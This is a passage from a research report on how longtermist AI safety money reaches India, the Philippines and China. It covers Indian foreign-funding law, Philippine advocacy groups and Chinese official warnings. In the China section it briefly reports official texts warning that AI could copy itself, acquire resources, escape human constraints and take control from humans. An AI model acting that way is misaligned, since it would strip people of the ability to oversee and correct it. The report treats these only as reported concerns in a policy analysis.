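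| Open Philanthropy's grant for Hindi translation | No separate figure | An individual | Unclear |
| Axiom Futures fellowship, 2024 | No figure | Axiom Futures or Impact Academy | Bangalore, with a week in London |
| Global AI Safety Fellowship | No figure | Impact Academy | Probably with partners in the US, Britain and Canada |
| EAGxIndia conferences | No figure | Conference organizers | India |

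It is unclear who paid for the two fellowships, so the table may include money from non-longtermist donors. A two-month fellowship for even ten people would cost far more than $7,000, so the true total for work in India is probably at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How a foreign grant reaches an Indian non-profit

A $50,000 gift from a San Francisco foundation to a new AI safety non-profit in Bangalore would fall under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), which replaced a 1976 law in 2010. Parliament tightened the Act in 2020.

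Lawyers would first check whether the money is a "foreign contribution". Under *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (India Code), the term covers donations from foreign foundations, companies and citizens. Sending the money through an Indian intermediary does not change its status.

The recipient must also be eligible. Political parties, election candidates, judges, public servants, news organizations and groups that the government has designated as political cannot take foreign contributions. These restrictions are unlikely to affect neural network researchers, but they pose a greater risk to a group campaigning for an AI law.

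Next, the non-profit needs permission to receive foreign funding. Full registration is open only to organizations that have operated for at least three years, according to PIB's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), a guide from the government's press office. A group founded in 2025 would normally have to wait until 2028. Until then, it can seek prior permission for a single project. This permission specifies the source, purpose, amount and period of the funding, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). The group would therefore have to apply again to accept money from a second donor.

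Foreign contributions to an Indian non-profit must arrive in a designated account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi. The non-profit can then move the money to other accounts. It can spend no more than 20% of each year's contributions on administration.

An Indian non-profit that receives foreign money cannot pass any of it on to another person or organization. This rule, in force since 2020, would block a foreign-funded regranting body of the kind Koskinen proposed for Japan. Longtermist funders often rely on chains in which large non-profits pass donations to smaller ones. Outlook Business' *FCRA Amendment Bill 2026 lets government take over NGO assets* (2026) traces the ban to official worries that such chains were hard to follow.

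Each year the non-profit files an audited return naming its donors. Rules from June 2026 require it to identify the original foreign donor even when the money came through an intermediary. If Moskovitz and Tuna's money came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the non-profit would have to name them. The government puts these returns in a searchable database, so grants to registered Indian groups should in time become easier to trace than grants in most other countries.

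Registration lasts five years. To renew it, an organization must have used at least 10 lakh rupees (one million, or about $11,000) of foreign money in the previous two years. A group whose only foreign income was a grant the size of the Hyderabad one could not renew.

A bill introduced in March 2026 would make the consequences of failing to renew a foreign-funding registration more severe. An organization could lose everything it had bought even partly with foreign money, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026). An AI lab might lose its computers. The New Indian Express' *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses* (2026) reports that Parliament sent the bill to a joint committee on 12 August. It was still there on 6 December, according to The New Indian Express' *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC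 report* (2026).

These rules do not ban foreign funding. About 16,200 associations had active registrations in 2024–25, and they received 22,963 crore rupees (about $2.7 billion), about 450 times the estimate above for all direct AI safety grants to Asia in 2025. The law also did not stop Open Philanthropy's air-quality work. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists $195,000 for that work in December 2024 to Janaagraha, a long-established Indian non-profit.

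The law mostly favours organizations that are old enough to register and can afford accountants. India's AI safety groups are young and run by volunteers, so they are at a disadvantage even if no official objects to their work. Policy groups face an extra risk of losing their registration, as the Centre for Policy Research, one of Delhi's best-known think tanks, did in 2024. The centre disputes the allegations against it.

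### What companies, individuals and universities can do

The simplest alternative is to pay for goods or services. Fees for those provided in the ordinary course of business are not foreign contributions, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *FCRA FAQs* (2022) reiterates. An American lab can therefore pay an Indian company to test a model, or hire a researcher in Chennai as a contractor. Tax and foreign-exchange rules still apply, and a donor could not safely avoid the restrictions on foreign contributions just by calling a gift a fee.

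Independent researchers seeking grants are in a more awkward position. The Act's definition of "person" includes individuals. BRLF's *Session 4 FCRA* (2023), training slides from an Indian rural development foundation, states that recipients must have a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme and either registration or prior permission. Someone studying interpretability at home does not obviously have such a programme. The Act mentions scholarships and stipends only as exceptions for people it would otherwise bar, such as public servants.

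Funders' lawyers may reasonably hesitate over grants to India. EA Funds' application form at one time asked people whether they were applying from India or China, because legal and administrative requirements made those applications take longer to review. An applicant in India seeking $10,000 could easily lose out to someone in London whose application didn't need the longer review.

Universities can take donations if they register or get prior permission, and they can do research under contract. The government can also exempt organizations from the Act, and has exempted bodies set up by statute whose accounts the national auditor checks, including many public universities. But a professor at a government-controlled institute may be barred from accepting a grant personally, and needs permission before taking a free trip abroad, though employees of private companies do not.

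The Act does not cover donations from Indian donors. It generally does not cover Indian citizens living abroad who give their own savings either, because the only individuals on its list of foreign sources are citizens of other countries. An Indian citizen working as an engineer at a San Francisco AI company could therefore fund a fellowship in Bangalore more easily than a founder of the company who is not an Indian citizen.

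Animal welfare groups have made the most progress in organizing domestic donors. The India Animal Welfare Funding Circle opened a round in January 2026 with grants of up to 75 lakh rupees (about $80,000) and hoped to attract Indian foundations and wealthy families as donors. AI safety appears to have no equivalent, although 55.9% of respondents to the conference survey wanted India-focused funding circles or project incubators.

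### Indians in American and British accounts

In the 2022 effective altruism survey, 1.8% of respondents were originally from India, but less than half that share lived there. The emigrants had most often moved to the United States. Those who remained were among the youngest respondents of any country and were very often students, so some have probably left since.

The survey covers the whole movement and does not report on AI researchers separately. But the pattern affects how grants are counted by country. If an American lab uses a $100,000 grant to hire a graduate who moves from Chennai to Berkeley, databases record an American grant. They would record the same thing if the graduate worked for the lab remotely from Chennai, even though all the work would be done in India.

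Training programmes also make it hard to tell how much funding reaches India. Axiom Futures invited people to meet its staff at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that received about $1.65 million in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025). That is 235 times the Hyderabad grant, and a small part of it may have benefited Indian researchers.

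If people of Indian origin received 1.8% of the $566 million that Manifund's figures imply for 2025, their share would be about $10 million, more than the estimate for direct grants to the whole of Asia. This crude calculation assumes that Indians in the movement are as likely as other members to work on AI safety and cost as much to employ. The real figure could be several times lower, but it would still almost certainly be much larger than what Indian institutions receive.

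### Who pays for responsible AI

The Indian government is the largest domestic funder of AI. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Most of the money was for computing power, start-ups and research centres. The part for "safe and trusted AI" was 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total. The first projects in that part covered topics such as biased algorithms, privacy and explaining automated decisions.

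That is a tiny share, but it is more than 350 times Open Philanthropy's course grant. A computer scientist in India who wants local money for safety research therefore has good reason to work on responsible AI.

Companies also pay for some of this work. In December 2022 Google announced $1 million for a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Chennai. OpenAI has mainly supported practical applications. siliconindia's *OpenAI Expands AI for Impact Initiative to India* reports $150,000 in credits for 11 non-profits working in areas such as health, education and farming. That averages about $13,600 each, twice what AI Safety India had asked for. However, the non-profits can spend the credits only on OpenAI's own models.

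Other foundations funded research on technology and rights before AI safety groups appeared. The Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore began with core funding from the Kusuma Trust, set up by the Indian-born businessman Anurag Dikshit. The centre has written about privacy and later about AI, and its researchers worried about a national identity database for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

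### The AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits. The first, in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on extreme risks. By 2025, when Paris held the AI Action Summit, governments had already shifted much of their attention from those risks to investment and adoption. India called its event the AI Impact Summit and devoted one of its seven working groups to safe and trusted AI.

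Another working group dealt with access to computing power, data and models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the group's work resulted in a charter on the "Democratic Diffusion of AI Resources", which the summit's final declaration adopted, and a platform called MAITRI to help countries share what they need to build AI. Saurabh Garg, an Indian official who took part, linked both to India's experience with digital identity and payment systems. These proposals stem from a worry that poor countries will have too little AI, whereas someone who fears superintelligence might want the most powerful systems to spread more slowly.

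Much of the pressure to discuss extreme risks came from visitors. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, was planning a ministerial session with Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre and two international groups, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and AI Safety Connect. Russell was due to speak there about red lines for AI. The session's announced subject was AI emergencies such as deepfake fraud and cyberattacks, which a minister could take seriously without believing that AI might cause extinction. Plans also included a reception for the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

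Indian groups used the summit to get organized. They met online on 4 February, partly to coordinate before it, at an event presented by BlueDot Impact, a British organization with a large Open Philanthropy grant. Longtermist money therefore supported some of the people who raised the issue of safety around the summit, mostly through organizations based outside India.

### Missing money or other priorities

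Organizers in India argue, plausibly, that concern about extinction stays quiet there because of a lack of money. Their members put AI safety at the top of the conference agenda but could not find jobs in it. Google gave professors in Chennai $1 million for a centre for responsible AI. A similar sum for research on loss of control would probably have led a few professors in India to discuss that risk in the newspapers. Without such posts, people who want to work on extreme risks have to volunteer, change subject or leave India.

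The Indian government set its AI priorities before the shortage of local grants arose, so the shortage did not cause them. Its 2018 national strategy, published under the slogan "AI for All", chose health care, farming, education, cities and transport, at a time when longtermist funders were giving little to AI safety outside a few Western countries. Many people in India lack a good doctor or teacher, so ministers have obvious reasons to ask what AI can do about that before asking whether it could end humanity.

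Singapore had both foreign-funded safety groups and a receptive government, but its ministers still talked mainly about trust, jobs and cybersecurity. India has more than 200 times as many people and a much larger bureaucracy, so a few million dollars there would be unlikely to change how officials talk about AI by itself.

Development priorities therefore seem to explain most of what the Indian government says about AI, while a lack of funding better explains why so few Indian organizations say anything different. Grants to Western institutions may even worsen this shortage, because a fellowship that moves an engineer worried about AI from Bangalore to Berkeley brings another Indian into the field but leaves fewer people in India to challenge government policy.

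## The Philippines and AI Safety Asia: from training courses to parliament

A small Philippine group trained a legislative researcher in AI governance, and it reports that he then introduced the idea of catastrophic AI risk into a House of Representatives resolution. If so, a few months of foreign-backed teaching changed the text of a parliamentary resolution. Other sources confirm parts of this account, but not the crucial part.

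### The community behind the groups

Kate Lupango, Tanya Quijano and Brian Tan founded EA Philippines in November 2018. In late 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had funded no organizers in Asia a year earlier, began paying them to build the group. By early 2024 EA Philippines counted more than 300 people who had finished an introductory course, three student chapters, and at least 14 organizations in the country with similar aims. The group's ten community events in the year to March 2025 drew an average of 13 people, though at least 69 Filipinos attended an effective altruism conference in Singapore in 2024.

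| Recipient | Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Philippines | Centre for Effective Altruism | Late 2020 to end of 2021 | No figure |
| EA Philippines | EA Infrastructure Fund | 2022 | $89,350 |
| EA Philippines | EA Infrastructure Fund | Six months of 2023 | $45,311 |
| EA Philippines | Meta Charity Funding Circle | April 2024 to March 2025 | $43,772 |
| EA Philippines | Centre for Effective Altruism | April 2024 to March 2025 | $7,054 |
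| EA Philippines | Individual donors | April 2024 to March 2025 | $2,697 |
| WhiteBox Research | Several small grants | August 2023 to July 2024 | About $24,000 |
| AI Safety Diliman | Kairos | 2026 | No figure |

Known funding for EA Philippines totals about $188,000, all for general movement building. In August 2023 the EA Infrastructure Fund said it was short of money and gave the group a two-month exit grant instead of a renewal. New directors had to fundraise for their own pay, at hourly rates 40% lower than before. They beat their target of $43,000, but EA Philippines spent only about half of what it raised that year. The directors' half-time schedule was another constraint, and EA Philippines acknowledged that its growth had plateaued and that it received funds late because it had never registered as a legal entity.

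AI safety was an early interest. Tan spent a few days on an article about whether Filipinos could help solve the problem, which he shared in *Feedback request on EA Philippines career advice research*. He drew heavily on material from 80,000 Hours, a British careers charity in the movement, so he clearly got the ideas from abroad, through free reading. He later co-founded WhiteBox Research, which trained 13 people in Manila to study the inner workings of neural networks. The small grants in the table come from Longterm Wiki's *One year of 2.32 FTE salary split across five*, and WhiteBox may have received others.

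Another member, Lexley Villasis, helped give an introductory talk on AI safety at a community meeting in July 2023, according to EA Philippines' *June 2023 Newsletter* (2023). Villasis later led AI Safety Diliman, named after the Quezon City district that contains the University of the Philippines' main campus. The group now appears to call itself Safe AI Philippines (SAIPH), which has the same leaders and takes credit for the same course.

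A second group, AI for the Philippines (AI4PH), advises on AI policy, infrastructure and jobs. Lenz Dagohoy is a co-convenor of AI4PH and a co-founder of Safe AI Philippines, according to UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance*. When both groups speak in Congress, lawmakers may therefore be hearing from the same small circle of people. Not everyone in that circle came through effective altruism, though. Safe AI Philippines' growth director started out in a youth climate campaign that helped to stop coal plants in his province, according to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fiel Aquino*.

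### A course on AI governance

AI Safety Diliman's first AI Governance Accelerator was a ten-week course, with applications due by 8 February 2026 and final presentations on 24 May. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) names three supporters: Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for AI safety work; the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced technology; and AI Safety Network. The Berkeley initiative was the fiscal sponsor, so a donor's database could record money for this Quezon City course as a grant to an organization in California.

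Most of the course's projects fit the responsible-AI framing, though its backers might suggest a focus on extinction. One team tested how chatbots answer questions about the impeachment of the vice-president, Sara Duterte. Another ran workshops with call-centre and other outsourcing workers on how AI tools change their targets and the way they are monitored. A third team's project, on turning safety principles into law, covered "systemic and cross-border AI risks", which could include extreme ones. The organizers said they wanted rules suited to Philippine conditions instead of copies of Western ones.

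### From the course to the House

The researcher is Yanro Ferrer, who also lectures at Ateneo de Manila University. Ajay, the Tokyo engineer who argued that Japan needs a strategy before it needs money, gives the fullest account. He says Ferrer used his job in the House to introduce the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, in House Resolution 971, which called for safety standards and ways to assess and oversee risk. *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub*, a funding request from Safe AI Philippines, says much the same without naming Ferrer, but gives the phrase as "catastrophic AI risk".

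A House working group is drafting an Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. Safe AI Philippines says it is one of ten civil society organizations advising the group. According to Ajay, its representatives proposed an AI Resilience Institute on 13 July 2026 to audit systems and set standards. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers at companies that use AI, and a national AI commission that would put diplomacy first.

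Two sources confirm that the meeting took place. *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*, from UP CIDS, a policy centre at the University of the Philippines, describes it, and *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), a Philstar.com news report, puts attendance at about 60.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ferrer took the course | His byline in a national newspaper |
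| He drafts bills for a member of the House | The same byline |
| He put the phrase into Resolution 971 | Only Ajay and Safe AI Philippines |
| He got the idea from the course | Implied, but nobody says so outright |
| The House working group met on 13 July 2026 | UP CIDS and Philstar.com |
| Safe AI Philippines advised the working group | Only Ajay and Safe AI Philippines |
| Its advice changed the bill | Nobody claims this |

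The third and fourth steps matter most, and they are the weakest. The text of the resolution does not appear to be online, so it is hard to check the phrase, the date or whether the House ever adopted it. Ajay works in Tokyo and probably heard the story from the group, in which case both accounts have the same source. The date is crucial because the course cannot have inspired the resolution if a member filed it before the course began. Ferrer may also have known the phrase already, and may have applied because he was already interested in such risks.

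There is less reason to doubt that Safe AI Philippines took part in the working group. Ajay's post includes a photograph of its representatives there, and a false claim about a meeting with 60 people would be easy to expose. UP CIDS does not mention the group, but its article is mainly about its own policy brief.

Even if every step is true, the result is modest. A House resolution does not make law, and "catastrophic" can describe a power grid failure as well as human extinction.

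### What the trained researcher argued for

Ferrer's published views are better evidence of what he took from the course. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), Ferrer and Edsel Tupaz, a lawyer who was on the same course, criticized Congress for copying the European Union's AI Act. They thanked Dagohoy, Villasis and a supervisor with a post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

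Many of the bills set special duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Ferrer and Tupaz objected that no Philippine company builds such models and that Philippine courts may have no power over the foreign companies that do. They were more worried about the outsourcing industry, which employed 1.57 million people in 2023, and about deepfakes that politicians were already sharing.

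They proposed basing a company's duties on what it does instead of what kind of company it is. Their example is a lending app company that builds a credit-scoring model, supplies it to banks and uses it on its own borrowers. The company would have to tell people when it scores them, allow audits when it supplies the model, and explain its decision when it refuses a loan.

This argument is sensible, but it is an odd one to hear from the man whom the group credits with bringing catastrophic risk into Congress. The 10^25 threshold singles out the most powerful models, so it is probably the part of the bills closest to what longtermist funders worry about, yet he thought lawmakers were paying such models too much attention.

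### What Congress was already discussing

Congress took an interest in AI independently of the course. Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) counted about 40 House bills and seven Senate bills on the subject. *House Bill No. 57*, which Representative Raymond Adrian Salceda introduced in 2025, proposed an AI Safety Research Fund and moratoriums in response to emerging threats. On 11 February 2026, three days after applications for the course closed, the Speaker of the House warned that people could use AI for terrorism, as *Asean must pursue law on responsible AI use* (2026) reported. By 12 March, the House committee was drafting its AI law.

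The draft the working group discussed in July leans towards promoting AI. It would pay for computing access for Filipino researchers and encourage small businesses and schools to use AI. Much of the debate was about ordinary administration. In a poll that UP CIDS ran at a forum in May, 51% of respondents wanted a commission to oversee AI, but they disagreed about which part of government it should belong to. In the same poll, 92% supported imprisonment as a penalty.

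President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. then signed an executive order without waiting for the law. The order adopted a national AI framework and created a council of government agencies to coordinate it, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). Ferrer and Tupaz had suggested in June that agencies could start coordinating through an executive order, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the order, since several bills had already proposed a national AI council.

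### A request to foreign donors

Safe AI Philippines writes rather differently when it asks AI safety donors for money. Its Manifund request, made with a youth policy group, is about a planned American-backed technology zone. Senate records suggest that data centres there could draw three gigawatts of power, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

The group found that Philippine export controls miss the most advanced AI chips. The rules score chips on their speed at very precise, 64-bit calculations, and controls start at a score of 70. Nvidia's H100 scores about 20. The newer B200 is several times better for AI but scores only about 12, because its designers gave up some 64-bit speed to make less precise calculations faster. The group wants officials to list such chips by the manufacturer's product codes, which would need no new law and would let inspectors check where the chips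 are.

In the request, the group argues that this would help enforce a future agreement between the US and China to restrict the most powerful AI. That is much closer to the extinction-risk framing than anything in Ferrer and Tupaz's article, although Dagohoy and Villasis were involved in both. They may have chosen the arguments most relevant to each audience, but the difference makes their private priorities hard to infer. The group asked for $10,000 to $50,000 for work due to finish by 30 November 2026. As of September, nobody had offered any money.

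### AI Safety Asia and its two kinds of funder

AI Safety Asia has received two known grants totaling $210,000, more than EA Philippines is known to have raised from 2022 to early 2025. It calls itself a global non-profit, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists it in Manila. WhiteBox Research and a Philippine science agency supported one of its first events, an online discussion in October 2024 on whether AI safety was about existential risks or a wider range of dangers.

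At that time AI Safety Asia described itself as "dedicated to reducing catastrophic AI risks" (DOST-ASTI, *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable*, 2024). By August 2025 it wanted to make Asia a leader in safe and responsible AI. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), published that month with the Brookings Institution, drew on six of AI Safety Asia's discussions with officials, companies and academics. The report combines managing catastrophic risk with support for open-source AI and models that work in local languages. In early 2026 AI Safety Asia described its focus as "reducing the risks of AI adoption".

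In 2025, Luminate gave the organization a 12-month grant of $110,000 through the DotAsia Foundation. The organization may have softened its language to please Luminate, which seems more interested in misinformation than in extinction. Without the month of the grant, it is unclear whether the money or the new language came first.

The other grant makes this explanation less convincing. AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* is framed around adoption risks, though it was posted on Manifund, where many donors care mainly about catastrophic risk. JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund still offered the full $100,000. Of that, $60,000 was for a 55-minute session with ministers, follow-up calls and a short private memo, and the rest was for work on a reception. The proposal did touch on extreme dangers, since AI Safety Asia tagged it "Global catastrophic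 risks" and planned to have Russell speak, but the session itself was about nearer emergencies such as deepfake fraud.

AI Safety Asia probably used the softer language more for the officials it wanted to involve than for either funder. Zhang's fund could hope that the same contacts would help in a worse emergency, and a foundation concerned with misinformation could value the deepfake work for its own sake.

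## China and South Korea: concern about extreme AI risk and its foreign funding

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. No known longtermist grant to an AI safety organization in mainland China could explain the warning. But American and European longtermist donors had helped pay for meetings where senior Chinese scientists discussed the same danger, and some had funded the institutes of Western authors whom those scientists read.

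### Direct grants and Concordia AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not recommend grants to Chinese organizations, and the sample of Open Philanthropy grants described above included none. Open Philanthropy's translation grants did not cover Chinese either. Some money may still have reached Chinese organizations, since public databases omit many small grants, and a funder who feared trouble for a Chinese recipient would have good reason not to name it publicly. Hong Kong's effective altruist group had paid organizers, but mainland law treats a Hong Kong charity as an overseas organization.

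Concordia AI, the Beijing group that worked on the 2026 revision of the Singapore Consensus, is the mainland organization most like a Western AI safety non-profit. In July 2025 it and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, including loss of control.

Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, used to be an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. His biography for the 2025 Singapore conference, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), calls Concordia a social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose, and names no donor, client or investor. Social enterprises usually earn at least part of their income from fees. If a foreign foundation paid Concordia for a report on Chinese AI policy, the payment would be a purchase, so it might not appear in a list of grants.

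Tse is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy has funded. The affiliation is a personal link to longtermist circles, but it doesn't mean that Tse draws a salary or that Concordia is a grantee.

### Law, suspicion and the movement's own caution

A foreign foundation that wants to fund an AI safety group in China must comply with the country's law on overseas non-governmental organizations, which the Ministry of Public Security has administered since it took effect on 1 January 2017. The foundation can open a representative office if it has been active abroad for at least two years and an approved Chinese body agrees to supervise it. Alternatively, it can carry out a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a university or a registered association, which must file the activity with the police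 at least 15 days in advance.

Under China's law on overseas non-profits, Chinese groups and individuals may not take money for activities in the mainland from an overseas non-profit unless it has registered a representative office there or filed for temporary activities. The law also bars overseas non-profits from funding political or profit-making activities. Research on neural networks is probably allowed, but a paper urging Beijing to sign a treaty might count as political, and a grant to a social enterprise registered as a company could break the ban on funding profit-making activities. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so a conference is much easier to arrange than a grant.

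Much of the paperwork for foreign funding in China falls on the donor, whereas in India most of it falls on the recipient. The Chinese supervisor also has to answer for the foreign donor's conduct, and few officials have any reason to volunteer for that role.

A legal grant could still do political damage. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinating the pace of AI development worldwide. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A professor in Beijing who made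 a similar proposal with an American foundation's money would be easy to attack.

Donors would be open to political attack at home too. Lee also reports that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority and not as a foreign demand. He compares it to climate change, which he thinks Chinese leaders came to take seriously in the late 2000s. If he is right, a foreign grant meant to promote AI safety in China could set it back.

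Effective altruists had worried about this for years. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised them not to rush to translate their ideas for countries such as China, because clumsy first translations and bad first impressions tend to stick. He preferred to wait for people who knew both the ideas and the country well. Some Chinese people in these circles went further and wanted to keep AI safety separate from effective altruism altogether. In their experience, colleagues readily accepted that the risk was real but found the movement's enthusiasm for helping strangers naive.

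By October 2026, several projects, such as Babel Translation, were bringing AI safety or rationalist writing to Chinese readers. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) welcomes these projects and sees them as groundwork for an international pause in AI development. That goal is close to what Yuyuan Tantian suspects foreigners of wanting.

### Chinese warnings from 2015 to 2026

| Date | Text or event | Known link to longtermist money |
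|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Open Philanthropy funded his institute, but only later |
| 2018 | Zhao Tingyang's essay on AI's distant dangers | None |
| 2020 | Chinese edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* | Open Philanthropy had funded his centre since 2016 |
| 2021 | Paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues | None, apart from its debt to Bostrom |
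| May 2023 | Chinese scientists sign the extinction statement | Open Philanthropy had funded the organizers |
| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety | Longtermist donors funded the organizers |
| September 2024 | First official AI Safety Governance Framework | None |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | None |

By 2018, Zhao, a well-known philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was already writing about extreme AI risk in a Chinese-language academic journal. He separated AI's near dangers from its distant ones. His distant worry was that a machine with a mind of its own could end the period in which humans are in charge.

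The 2021 paper shows more obvious foreign influence. Huang and Gao, both computer scientists at Peking University, and several colleagues discussed how to guard against the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They drew on Bostrom and named three sources of danger: models that nobody can fully interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the possibility that a system could become conscious and might then be impossible to control. Their remedies included limits on the values and motives that developers build into such a system.

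Both men were influential. Huang was a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a large state-backed research institute, and Gao had lectured to the Politburo on AI in October 2018. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that leading scientists help inspire and frame Chinese policy, which does not all come from Xi Jinping.

Russell's *Human Compatible* is a better example of longtermist funding behind an idea that reached China. Open Philanthropy gave his centre at Berkeley about $5.6 million at its launch in 2016, three years before the book came out in English. The grant may have given him time and colleagues, but his warnings predate the centre, and a commercial publisher brought out the Chinese edition.

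Western writers sometimes reached Chinese readers without a publisher or funder arranging it. In March 2023, an official newspaper for Chinese social scientists ran an article by two foreigners on the risk of extinction from AI. The newspaper's editors had approached the two after seeing an earlier piece in *Time*.

The Chinese signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That July, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind the statement, had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The signatories received no money for signing, so their signatures are decent evidence of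 what they believed.

Similar concerns then appeared in official documents. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. It was mostly about ordinary harms, but near the end of its list of risks it mentioned that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and referred to dangers to human survival. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes another update in September 2026, released quietly while Beijing was turning down Amodei's proposal.

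State newspapers had begun to print much the same concern. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* published *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng. *Superintelligence development* (2026), China Daily's English extracts from the conversation, says that it is better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster, and that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

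### What the *Qiushi* essay says

Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, lists dangers that cross borders, including deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay calls the next danger more alarming. The most advanced models, according to the essay, already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself faster and faster, they might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

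The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest concerns the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international rule-making, and the export controls of "individual countries", which clearly means the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, thinks no equally authoritative Chinese outlet had used stronger language on existential risk. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The key phrase is also slightly ambiguous, because some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

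The sentence was deliberate. Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shorter version for the journal's website, repeated it word for word on 27 November.

Two months earlier, in September 2026, other officials had emphasized different things. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay on the dangers of AI that put social instability from deepfakes and influence campaigns first and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay does not mention extinction. During his visit to Washington later that month, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but he and Trump did not agree to slow anything down.

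Public concern in China seems to lag behind the concern expressed in *Qiushi*. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) finds that AI doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. If an AI system went rogue, the government could cut its power, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. People who trust the state to do this have less reason to fear losing control of AI, though it would work only if officials noticed the problem in time.

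People inside Chinese AI companies who worry about AI may be worried about something other than extreme risk. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates parts of a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few companies own the best AI and everyone else has much weaker versions, and he particularly distrusts Anthropic. He keeps working because his rivals would build the systems anyway. Western safety advocates would recognize this description of a race, but many would consider it dangerous to provide cheap and open access to the most powerful models, as Liu proposes.

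jacquesthibs has a similar impression of Chinese AI companies as a whole. Their leaders expect AI to match people and talk openly of models that train themselves, but few seem to expect systems that far surpass humanity, which is where most arguments about extinction begin.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most direct link between longtermist money and Chinese scientists is a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The first was near Oxford in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Western conveners included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Chinese conveners included Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at Tsinghua.

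The joint statement from the Oxford meeting called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and the one from the Beijing meeting, quoted earlier, proposed red lines. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the Beijing meeting, so a Chinese institution probably paid some of the costs.

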